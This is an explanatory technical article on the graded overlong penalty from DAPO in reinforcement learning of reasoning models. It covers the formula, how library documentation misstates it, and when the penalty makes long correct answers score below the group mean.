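# Graded penalties for overlong answers in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

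## Why does the maximum answer length cause trouble in training?

A graded overlong penalty reduces a language model's reward during training when its answer comes close to the maximum permitted length. Developers use it in the reinforcement learning of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The best-known version comes from *DAPO*, a training recipe that Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025. The penalty is meant to counter a side effect that the length limit has because of how this kind of training assigns credit.

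### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reasoning models mostly train on tasks whose answers a program can check. The two standard cases are math problems, where the final answer has to match the known solution, and code, which has to pass its test suite (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

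In training, the model samples several complete answers, including the reasoning, to a prompt such as a competition problem. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek's model R1-Zero with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step.

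A checker then gives each rollout a correctness reward. Yu and colleagues use +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, while *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0. The checker evaluates only the final answer, not the thousands of words of reasoning before it.

The raw reward does not yet determine the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work discussed here, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and computes a group-relative advantage:

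$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, and the rewards are +1 for right and −1 for wrong. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all 16 rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

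The update makes a rollout's tokens (the words and word fragments the model writes) more probable where the advantage is positive and less probable where it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move these probabilities. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout, so a single judgment of the final answer applies to every reasoning step, whether good or bad.

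### Why training needs a cap

A model writes one token at a time until it produces a special token that marks the end, which may happen late or never. Developers therefore set a generation cap, L_max, and the software stops any rollout that reaches it. A rollout stopped before the model has finished is called a truncated rollout. The experiments in *PAEC* (2026) used a cap of 3,072 tokens for lack of computing power, Yu and colleagues allowed 20,480, and Guo and colleagues began at 32,768 and later doubled that.

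Memory is one reason for limiting answer length. During generation, the hardware keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), a study from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua, reports that the cache of a single rollout can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. Once memory runs out, the system has to evict some unfinished rollouts and recompute their cached state later.

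The other reason is that the longest answers hold up training. In synchronous training, the update cannot start until every rollout in the batch is finished, and lengths vary widely. *RollPacker* (2025) measured three quarters of answers ending within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000. *BatchGen* (2026) describes batches of 256 rollouts in which the last eight or fewer, each more than 40,000 tokens long, took between 30 and 80 per cent of the generation time, with most processors idle. Generation took 63 to 87 per cent of each training iteration in the three production workloads that Qin and colleagues measured, so the longest answers account for a large part of total training time.

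Better scheduling recovers little of that time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that the longest rollout set the minimum duration of a step in every workload they tested. Even a scheduler given all lengths in advance finished within 0.2 per cent of the ordinary one. Shortening the step further therefore requires generating the longest rollout faster or stopping it early, as a cap does.

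A low cap also saves money. He and colleagues trained one model with a cap of 16,000 tokens throughout and another with a cap of 8,000 at first and 16,000 later. Both converged to about 60 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but the staged run needed roughly 100 fewer training hours over 1,000 steps. However, the longest rollouts often belong to the hardest problems, so a developer cannot keep lowering the cap to reduce waiting without losing some of the learning signal from those problems. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system built to address this conflict, treats that signal as indispensable.

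### Why rollouts grow towards the cap

A length cap that is generous early in training may become too tight later. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily during training, even though length was not rewarded. They attribute this to the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time. When they raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, both answer length and performance jumped, so the old cap had probably been preventing some useful reasoning.

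*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation for longer answers, a bias in the original GRPO loss. The loss averages over the tokens in each rollout, which divides the advantage by the rollout's length. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, each token carries a weight of −0.00058 in a 1,000-token rollout and −0.000058 in a 10,000-token one. The loss therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so wrong answers grow longer. Among right answers, the bias favours shorter ones.

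Whether answers grow or shrink should depend on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that low accuracy pushes lengths up and high accuracy pushes them down. It also argues that the two contributions roughly balance under GRPO, which would make the effect smaller than Liu and colleagues suggest. Yu and colleagues, however, saw what they call an unhealthy increase in length under per-rollout averaging, and they switched to averaging over all tokens in the group. In their runs, length could also stagnate or decline for considerable periods.

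The average rollout usually stays well below the cap, but the longest ones reach it. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites Light-R1, a run with a 24,000-token limit in which lengths settled at about 9,000. On a set of competition problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens, Gholipour and colleagues measured a median length of 5,434 and a 99th percentile equal to the cap.

### What goes wrong at the cap

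A truncated rollout normally has no final answer, because the answer comes last. The checker finds no match for the solution and scores the rollout as wrong. As He and colleagues note, this happens even when the rollout would have been correct with more tokens.

In the group of 16 from above, with four right answers and a cap of 20,480 tokens, rollout A solves the problem and stops at token 20,470. Rollout B takes the same steps in slightly more words and would need 20,490 tokens, so the software cuts it off just before the answer appears.

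| Rollout | Length in tokens | Final answer | Correctness reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,470 | right | +1 | +1.73 |
| B, cut off at the cap | 20,480 | missing | −1 | −0.58 |
| B, had the cap been slightly higher | 20,490 | right | +1 | +1.48 |

The update encourages the reasoning in A and discourages nearly identical reasoning in B. The reward also doesn't reflect how close A came to the length limit. Correct answers of 3,000 and 20,470 tokens both earn +1, but within a few more tokens the reward falls from +1 to −1. B therefore gets the same score as a rollout that finished early with a wrong answer.

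Yu and colleagues describe the penalty on truncated answers as a source of reward noise. They argue that it can fall on sound reasoning purely because of its length, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. This remains a common premise. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, describe truncated rollouts as a known source of reward noise. The amount of noise depends on the cap and the starting model. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, He and colleagues saw about 40 per cent of rollouts truncated at the start of training. In the *PAEC* runs, about a tenth were truncated at the start.

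There is a reason to be careful with the word "noise", though. He and colleagues show that when truncated rollouts score zero, the expected reward for a prompt $x$ splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid x] = p_{\text{finish}}(x) \cdot a_{\text{finish}}(x)$$

The expected reward is the probability that a rollout finishes under the cap multiplied by the accuracy of the rollouts that finish. Training can raise the reward by increasing either factor. If 60 per cent of rollouts finish and 70 per cent of those are right, the expected reward is 0.42. If 80 per cent finish and 60 per cent of those are right, it rises to 0.48. Similarly, during the first 100 steps of the 8,000-token run, overall accuracy rose because truncation fell sharply, while accuracy among finished rollouts dropped.

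A truncated rollout's low score is accurate if the reward is meant to measure whether the model reaches a right answer within the budget, but misleading if it is meant to track the quality of the reasoning. Calling the score misleading also assumes that a fair share of truncated rollouts were on their way to a right answer, which is not always true. Yu and colleagues themselves observe that excessively long rollouts often contain gibberish and repeated words. *Part I* (2025), the first instalment of a study of common reinforcement-learning tricks, finds that truncated rollouts are mostly unproductive at higher length limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the noise diminishes as the limit rises. The reward-noise argument is therefore strongest when the limit is short relative to what the problems require.

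### Three treatments

By default, answers cut off at the maximum length are scored as wrong and used in training like any others. This limit then acts as a length reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classifies it as one, with the context window (the amount of text the model has room for) as the target length.

Overlong filtering leaves truncated rollouts out of the training loss, so training neither encourages nor discourages their tokens, whatever the checker returned. Yu and colleagues first applied it to investigate how much harm the reward noise does.

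A filtered rollout can still influence the others through the group's mean and standard deviation. He and colleagues define one version of filtering that keeps the truncated rollout's reward in those statistics and one that removes it. Suppose that four of the twelve wrong rollouts in the example group are truncated. A right answer still has an advantage of +1.73 if their rewards are kept, but only +1.41 if they are removed, because it is then compared with eight wrong answers instead of twelve. A similar choice arises in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the expected reward, and this prediction replaces the group mean. Zhou and colleagues derive that, with an accurate critic, filtering truncated rollouts from the training of both networks makes training maximise the reward among finished rollouts and removes the probability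 of finishing from the objective.

A graded overlong penalty keeps truncated rollouts in the loss and starts deducting reward before a rollout reaches the maximum answer length. The deduction is zero up to a threshold, then grows with length across a buffer of tokens just below the maximum. A correct rollout that ends ten tokens short of the maximum would therefore lose part of its reward.

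## How does DAPO compute the penalty?

Yu and colleagues call their penalty Soft Overlong Punishment and make it depend on one quantity, the rollout's length in tokens. Equation 13 of their paper has three pieces:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & L_{\max} < |y| \end{cases}$$

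Here $y$ is the rollout, $|y|$ is its length, and $L_{\max}$ is the generation cap. $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the buffer and is unrelated to the memory cache used during generation. The threshold is $L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}$.

The DAPO runs used a cap of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, which puts the threshold at 16,384. A rollout of 16,000 tokens is below the threshold, so it gets no penalty. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the buffer, the second piece gives (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. At 20,480 tokens it gives −1. Each additional token in the buffer lowers the reward by 1/4,096, so a hundred extra tokens lower it by about 0.024.

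The third piece covers lengths above the cap, but it never applies with these settings because the software stops every rollout at 20,480 tokens. A truncated rollout has exactly that length and gets −1 from the second piece.

The graded part of the penalty affects only rollouts that finish, although Yu and colleagues introduce the penalty as a way to shape the reward of truncated rollouts. Truncated rollouts all have the same length, so they all get the same deduction of 1. Rollouts that end on their own in the last 4,096 tokens before the length limit get a deduction between 0 and 1, whether their answers are right or wrong.

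Most software adds a penalty factor λ, the largest possible deduction. With $B$ for the width of the buffer, the three pieces then fit on one line:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = -\lambda \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|y| - (L_{\max} - B)}{B}\right)\right)$$

Equation 13 is the case λ = 1.

### One deduction for the whole rollout

The formula gives each rollout a single number, which training adds to the correctness reward. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an incorrect one of the same length scores −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. GRPO and DAPO use this sum as the reward $r_i$ when they compute the group-relative advantage.

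*DAPO* follows GRPO in giving every token of a rollout the same advantage. Take the earlier group of 16 rollouts with four right answers, and suppose that one of the right answers has 18,432 tokens while all other rollouts stay below the threshold:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 18,432 tokens | 0.5 | +1.73 | +1.26 |
| Right, below the threshold (three) | 1 | +1.73 | +1.87 |
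| Wrong, below the threshold (twelve) | −1 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

The update applies the same +1.26 to all 18,432 tokens of the long rollout. Of these, 16,384, or eight ninths, come before the threshold, and the other 2,048 are inside the buffer. Even the opening line of the solution is therefore reinforced less because the rollout ended late.

The deduction therefore contains no information about which steps wasted tokens. The model can learn to finish earlier only because training compares many rollouts. A choice that tends to lead to long rollouts, such as checking every case by hand, gets a lower advantage on average than one that leads to short rollouts. An opening that appears in both long and short rollouts gets a mixture of lower and higher advantages. Penalising early tokens can be appropriate, since an early choice of method may have made the rollout long, but it can also make the model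 less likely to produce steps that had no effect on the length.

DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so a truncated rollout of 20,480 tokens also contributes ten times as many terms to the update as a rollout of 2,048 tokens.

DAPO also discards groups in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, and samples other prompts to replace them. The filter depends only on correctness, so DAPO discards a group of 16 right answers even if half of them ended in the buffer and their rewards differ. The penalty therefore affects training only through groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

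### Which length is the maximum?

The paper's wording makes the formula easy to misapply because "maximum" can mean either the threshold or the cap. Yu and colleagues write that the punishment interval applies once a rollout exceeds "the predefined maximum value". Their training details, which do not use the symbol $L_{\max}$, add a "soft punish cache" of 4,096 tokens to an "expected maximum length" of 16,384 tokens, for a generation maximum of 20,480.

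Only $L_{\max}$ = 20,480 fits the description. If $L_{\max}$ were 16,384, the penalty would begin at 12,288 tokens, 4,096 before the expected maximum instead of at it. Every rollout between 16,384 tokens and the cap would then lose a full point. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the open-source training framework on which DAPO runs, confirms the value of 20,480. It sets the maximum response length to that number and subtracts the 4,096-token buffer to get the expected length.

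Another common mistake is to treat $L_{\text{cache}}$ as the threshold instead of the width. It appeared in the documentation of ms-swift, a training toolkit also called Swift. In version 3.6, the page on *DAPO* gave this expression for the middle piece:

$$-\frac{L - L_{\text{cache}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}}, \qquad L_{\text{cache}} < L < L_{\max}$$

The same page recommended a value of 4,096 for $L_{\text{cache}}$. With a cap of 20,480, the formula would start the penalty at 4,096 tokens and spread it over the next 16,384, which swaps the threshold and the width. The deductions under the three readings are:

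| Length in tokens | Equation 13 with $L_{\max}$ = 20,480 | $L_{\max}$ misread as 16,384 | $L_{\text{cache}}$ misread as the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,240 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three give the same deduction at the cap, so checking truncated rollouts would not reveal the mistake. It would show up in a rollout of 16,000 tokens, which should have no deduction.

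Swift had corrected the formula by version 3.8, and the version 4.1 page on *DAPO* matches Equation 13. Even in version 3.6, Swift's separate *Reward Function* reference page correctly defined the penalty interval as `soft_max_length − soft_cache_length` to `soft_max_length`. But a developer who used the faulty formula to start the penalty at 16,384 tokens would have set `soft_cache_length` to 16,384, which starts the penalty at 4,096 tokens under the correct definition.

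This confusion doesn't change the penalty when the buffer is half as wide as the cap, because the threshold then equals the buffer's width. *ReSPO* (2026), which proposes another policy-optimisation method, used a cap of 8,192 tokens and a buffer of 4,096 in its experiments with a 30B model. Its pseudocode deducts `max(0, (length − 4096) / 4096)`, where the first 4,096 is the threshold and the second is the width. With these settings, the faulty Swift formula would give the same result. If a developer copied the pseudocode unchanged into a run with a cap of 20,480, the penalty would start at 4,096 tokens and reach 4 at the cap.

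*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) departs further from the original in its summary of DAPO. It defines $L_{\max}$ as the maximum desired length and adds a parameter for the slope and a floor for the reward. Equation 13 has no separate parameter for either, because the width fixes the slope and the penalty stops at −1. The summary also describes the penalty as an alternative to hard truncation, whereas DAPO uses both. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) restates the penalty more clearly, calling $L_{\max} - L_s$ the soft threshold and $L_s$ the width of the window.

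### The penalty in code

The calculation takes four lines:

```
threshold = cap - buffer
excess    = length - threshold
penalty   = min(-factor * excess / buffer, 0)
reward    = correctness + penalty
```

With DAPO's settings and a factor of 1, the threshold is 16,384 tokens. A right answer of 18,432 tokens exceeds it by 2,048, so the penalty is −0.5 and the reward is 0.5.

The `min` in the third line replaces the first piece of Equation 13. A 3,000-token rollout has an excess of −13,384, so the expression before the comma is about +3.27. The `min` caps this value at zero, so the rollout gets no penalty. Without this cap, short rollouts would earn a large bonus.

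These lines follow the calculation in verl, which omits the third piece and so doesn't limit the deduction. The omission is harmless as long as generation also stops at `cap`. If a developer raised the generation limit to 24,576 tokens but left `cap` at 20,480, a truncated rollout would lose 2 points instead of 1.

This mismatch can occur because verl has separate settings for the maximum response length under its data options and its rollout options. The rollout setting takes precedence during generation, according to verl's (2025) guide to training a Qwen3 model with DAPO. The DAPO recipe sets the length under the data options, so a developer who changes one value should check the other. The guide also recommends monitoring the share of clipped responses, since a value above 0.1 often means the cap is too low.

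### Settings in five training libraries

Besides verl and Swift, the libraries NeMo RL, RLinf and Trinity-RFT implement the same penalty under different names. NVIDIA documents NeMo RL in *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, and RLinf gives its settings in *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)*. AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.dapo_reward module* is the reference for Trinity-RFT.

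| Library | Generation cap | Width of the buffer | Threshold | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | `max_response_length` | `overlong_buffer.len` | cap − width | `overlong_buffer.penalty_factor` |
| NVIDIA's NeMo RL | `max_response_length` | `overlong_buffer_length` | cap − width | `overlong_buffer_penalty` |
| Swift | `soft_max_length` | `soft_cache_length` | cap − width | no setting; largest deduction is 1 |
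| RLinf | `max_length` | cap − threshold | `safe_length` | `len_reward_penalty` |
| AgentScope's Trinity-RFT | `max_response_length` | `cache_length` | cap − width | `penalty_factor` |

RLinf is the exception, because its users enter the threshold directly. Its example sets `safe_length` to 16,384 and `max_length` to 20,480, which leaves a buffer of 4,096. A developer moving from verl to RLinf cannot reuse the buffer length as `safe_length`, because the penalty would then start at 4,096 tokens.

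The descriptions beside the settings are not always reliable. According to the text of verl's recipe, the penalty grows as a rollout goes from 0 to 4,096 tokens over `max_response_length`. With that maximum set to 20,480, no rollout could exceed it, so none would be penalized. The code on the same page starts the penalty at 16,384 tokens, consistent with Equation 13.

The example configuration in NVIDIA's NeMo RL guide has two misleading comments. It labels the buffer length of 4,096 "Threshold before penalties apply" and the penalty of 1.0 "Penalty per excess token". According to the guide, the penalty starts above `max_response_length − overlong_buffer_length`, so 4,096 is the width of the buffer, not the threshold. Both comments also appear in version 0.5.0 of the guide.

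The second comment cannot be right if the function follows DAPO. At 1.0 per excess token, a rollout one token past the threshold would lose a whole point, and a truncated rollout would lose 4,096. The function reference, NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions*, describes DAPO's penalty as the only reward shaping the function currently supports. On that basis, 1.0 is the factor λ, which sets the deduction at the cap, and the deduction per excess token is 1/4,096. A developer who trusted the comment and entered 1/4,096 as the penalty would reduce the largest deduction to about 0.00024, effectively switching the penalty off. The function reference also describes the penalty as applying above `max_response_length`, the same mistake as in verl's text.

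inclusionAI's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)*, part of the documentation for the AReaL library, calls its `overlong_tokens` setting a "threshold of tokens at the tail". A number of tokens counted from the end is a width, despite the word "threshold".

The penalty factor multiplies the fraction of the buffer that a rollout has used. When a rollout has used half the buffer, a factor of 1 deducts 0.5 and a factor of 0.1 deducts 0.05. In the example, RLinf sets its coefficient to 0.1, and its length reward ranges from −1 to 0. If the coefficient multiplies that reward, the largest deduction is a tenth of DAPO's.

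The effect of the same factor also depends on the scale of the correctness reward. DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1 are 2 points apart, so the largest deduction, 1, is half the difference between a right and a wrong answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same deduction equals the whole difference. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* corrects for this by converting every DAPO reward $x$ to $(x + 1)/2$, which changes the rewards for right and wrong answers to 1 and 0 and halves the penalty.

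The Swift library gives 1.0 for a right answer and 0.0 for a wrong one, while its length penalty runs to −1. Adding the two with equal weight makes the penalty twice as heavy, relative to correctness, as in DAPO. NVIDIA's example avoids this problem by rescaling rewards from 0 to 1 so that they run from −1 to 1. The rescaling must come before the length deduction because it first clamps every reward to between 0 and 1, which would erase any deduction from a wrong answer.

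The libraries also differ in whether they combine the penalty with overlong filtering. verl leaves filtering out of its DAPO recipe because the two methods overlap. On its version 4.1 page on *DAPO*, Swift recommends settings that enable both. With both enabled, the tokens of truncated rollouts no longer receive the full deduction, and the penalty directly affects only rollouts that finish inside the buffer.

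## Can the penalty outweigh the reward for a correct answer?

If the penalty factor is too large relative to the correctness reward, an overlong right answer can score below a wrong one. Under DAPO's settings, every right answer scores higher than every wrong answer, regardless of length. Training can still discourage a right answer, because its group-relative advantage also depends on the scores of the other rollouts in the group.

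### When a right answer scores below a wrong one

A right answer scores lowest when it ends on the last permitted token, where it loses the whole penalty factor λ. A wrong answer scores highest when it stays below the threshold and loses nothing. Every right answer therefore outscores every wrong one only if

$$r_{\text{right}} - \lambda > r_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda < \Delta = r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}$$

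Here Δ is the gap between the two correctness rewards. The margin in the table is the lowest score of a right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one.

| Correctness rewards | λ | Right answers | Wrong answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (DAPO) | 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 | −1 |

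With the rewards in *DAPO*, a correct answer at the length cap scores 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a wrong answer with no length penalty. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the same penalty makes a correct answer at the cap tie with a short wrong one. This can happen with Swift's rewards. Rescaling the rewards to −1 and +1, as NVIDIA does, or halving the penalty makes the correct answer score higher again.

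If λ is larger than Δ, a right answer starts to score below a short wrong one partway through the buffer, at a fraction Δ/λ of its width. For example, with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a penalty factor of 2, and DAPO's lengths, this happens to any right answer longer than 18,432 tokens. A mismatch between verl's two length settings can have a similar effect. Even with DAPO's rewards, a deduction of 2 would lower a right answer's score from 1 to −1.

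The ordering condition compares finished answers, but partway through a hard problem, more reasoning may or may not lead to a right answer. Suppose that continuing into the buffer lowers the reward by $d$ and raises the probability of a right answer from $g$ to $s$. Continuing then raises the expected reward only if $(s - g)\,\Delta > d$. In DAPO, the deduction at 18,432 tokens is 0.5, so continuing to that length has to raise the probability by more than 25 percentage points. At the cap, this threshold is 50 points. With rewards of 1 and 0, the thresholds double to 50 and 100 points.

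In DAPO, an attempt that takes 18,432 tokens and succeeds one time in five has an expected reward of −1.1, while a short guess that is always wrong gets −1. The penalty can therefore favour giving up on a hard problem, even though a correct answer of that length would score higher than the guess.

### Rewards with more than two levels

Some developers grade answers on more than two levels, and the condition then applies to each pair of levels whose order they want to keep. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a rollout without a final answer in the required box. They added DAPO's length penalty with a factor of 1, a cap of 8,192 tokens and a buffer of 2,048.

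Under this scheme, right answers score between 0 and 1, wrong answers between −2 and −1, and rollouts without a boxed answer between −3 and −2. Every right answer therefore scores at least 1 more than any wrong one. But a wrong answer at the length cap ties with a short rollout that has no boxed answer, because their scores before the length penalty differ by only 1. A truncated rollout usually stops before the boxed answer, so it scores −3.

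Such a low score also changes the advantages of the other rollouts. Take a group of eight with four short right answers, three short wrong ones and one truncated rollout:

| Rollout | Correctness reward only | With DAPO's penalty | With the penalty and the third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short (four) | +1.00 | +0.96 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, short (three) | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Truncated (one) | −1.00 | −1.61 | −1.98 |

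The truncated rollout lowers the group mean and raises the standard deviation, so training discourages the ordinary wrong answers only about half as strongly as it would with the correctness reward alone.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) assigns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a rollout that exceeds the length limit, with no buffer before the limit. The stated reason is that about 10 per cent of the model's outputs repeated themselves excessively and became abnormally long. This penalty doesn't reduce the reward for a correct answer that finishes within the limit, but the method's separate length reward can.

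When answers can earn partial credit, even a modest length penalty can make a better answer score below a worse one. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, a judge model grades each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The length penalty, modelled on DAPO's, starts at twice the reference answer's length and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length. A fully correct answer keeps at least 0.5, so it always scores above an answer graded 0. However, neighbouring grades differ by only 0.25, and an answer more than three times as long as the reference loses more than that. A perfect answer at four times the reference length scores 0.5, less than a short answer graded 0.75.

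### Why training can discourage a right answer

Even when every right answer outscores every wrong one, a right answer can have a negative advantage. For example, a group of eight rollouts under DAPO's rewards might have six short right answers that score 1 each, one right answer that ends at the cap and scores 0, and one short wrong answer that scores −1. The mean reward is (6 + 0 − 1)/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, so the right answer at the cap is below the mean and has a negative advantage.

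| Rollout | Reward | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short (six) | 1 | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Right, at the cap (one) | 0 | +0.38 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, short (one) | −1 | −2.65 | −2.33 |

The long correct answer scores one point more than the wrong one, but its score is still below the group mean. The update therefore makes all the tokens in that answer less probable, including those that led to the correct result.

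The sign changes whenever the penalised reward falls below the group mean. If $p$ is the solve rate and $\bar{d}$ is the average deduction across the group, the mean is $r_{\text{right}} - \Delta(1-p) - \bar{d}$. A right answer with deduction $d$ thus has a negative advantage exactly when

$$d > \Delta\,(1 - p) + \bar{d}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the solve rate rises, so the reversal happens most easily on easy prompts. If only one of the $G$ rollouts has a deduction, then $\bar{d} = d/G$ and the condition becomes $d > \Delta w/(G-1)$, where $w$ is the number of wrong answers in the group. The table applies this to groups of 16 with DAPO's cap and buffer, and gives the length beyond which training discourages a correct answer if no other rollout reaches the buffer.

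| Wrong answers out of 16 | Solve rate | With rewards +1 and −1 | With rewards 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 16,930 tokens | 16,657 tokens |
| 2 | 88% | 17,476 | 16,930 |
| 4 | 75% | 18,568 | 17,476 |
| 6 | 63% | 19,661 | 18,022 |
| 8 | 50% | never | 18,568 |
| 12 | 25% | never | 19,661 |

With DAPO's rewards, the reversal needs at least nine right answers in a group of 16. With rewards of 1 and 0, it needs only two, because the deduction is the same but the gap between the rewards is half as large. A penalty factor of at most Δ/(G − 1), where Δ is the gap between the rewards and G is the group size, prevents the reversal in every group that contains a wrong answer. For DAPO's rewards and groups of 16, this limit is about 0.13, so the factor of 0.1 in RLinf's example would be safe, but DAPO's own factor of 1 is too large.

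A long correct answer is less likely to get a negative advantage when other rollouts in the group are also long, because their penalties lower the group's mean reward. Suppose that nine of 16 rollouts are correct and short, one is correct but at the length cap, and six are wrong. The long correct answer has an advantage of −0.20 if the wrong answers are short and +0.13 if all six are truncated.

The lower mean can also turn the advantage of a wrong answer positive. With DAPO's rewards, a wrong answer below the length threshold has a positive advantage when the group's average deduction exceeds twice its solve rate. In a group of eight with one short right answer, three short wrong ones and four truncated rollouts, the short wrong answers have an advantage of +0.26, compared with −0.38 without the penalty. At the truncation rate of about 40 per cent that He and colleagues saw early in their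 8,000-token run, DAPO's penalty would encourage short wrong answers on any prompt with a solve rate below 20 per cent.

### Does the reversal harm training?

Other length penalties can cause the same problem as DAPO's. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six rollouts, three correct with a reward of 1 and three wrong with a reward of 0. A length penalty, applied only to the correct answers, lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer, at 4,000 tokens, falls from 1 to −0.17, even though half the group is wrong. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes the same risk for any length reward with a constant coefficient, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes it for groups in which nearly every answer is correct.

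A negative advantage for a correct answer is not necessarily a mistake. Subtracting the group mean leaves the objective essentially unchanged, and it still scores a long correct answer above a wrong one. If the model already solves a prompt in 3,000 tokens most of the time, making a 20,000-token solution less likely shifts probability mainly to the shorter solutions. The negative advantage does harm if its effect carries over to other prompts. A model that learns not to check its work on easy problems may also stop checking on hard ones, where it needs the checks to reach the answer.

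*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports a training run that may show such harm. Its length reward gives 1 to the shorter half of a group's correct answers, 0.5 to the longer half, and 0 to wrong answers. At a solve rate of $p$, the group's mean reward is 0.75$p$, so the longer correct answers score below the mean once $p$ exceeds 2/3, which is 11 or more correct answers in a group of 16.

Vollmer trained a 10-billion-parameter model with this reward on maths and science problems. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 43.94 per cent at step 40 to 34.34 per cent at step 78. On the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) of February 2026, it fell from 42.42 per cent at step 50 to 24.24 per cent at step 78. He attributes the decline to the reversal, since the solve rate had risen during training and more groups had solve rates above 2/3.

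The run doesn't isolate this reversal as the cause of the drop. The average solve rate was about 57 per cent, so the reversal affected some groups and not others. The median answer on GPQA Diamond shrank from 1,122 to 676 tokens between steps 40 and 78. Overly short reasoning could have reduced accuracy even if every right answer had kept a positive advantage. The HMMT scores are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the drop amounts to six problems.

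His remedy is to raise any negative advantage of a right answer to zero. In the earlier group of eight, this would change the long right answer's −0.90 to 0, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Vollmer used this clamp for three other specialised versions of the model, but did not repeat the declining run with the clamp. One of the three gained 21 points on HMMT over the shared starting model, but the run without the clamp had gained 24 points in its first 40 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about the clamp's effect.

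An earlier stage of the same project gives some evidence that brevity can carry over between tasks. About three quarters of its prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need only a few hundred tokens, and none were science questions. After 198 steps, answers on GPQA Diamond were about a fifth as long, and accuracy had fallen from 52 to 43 per cent. Vollmer attributes this to the reward for short answers on the easy tasks. The response cap also fell from 49,152 to 20,480 tokens during this stage, which may have contributed.

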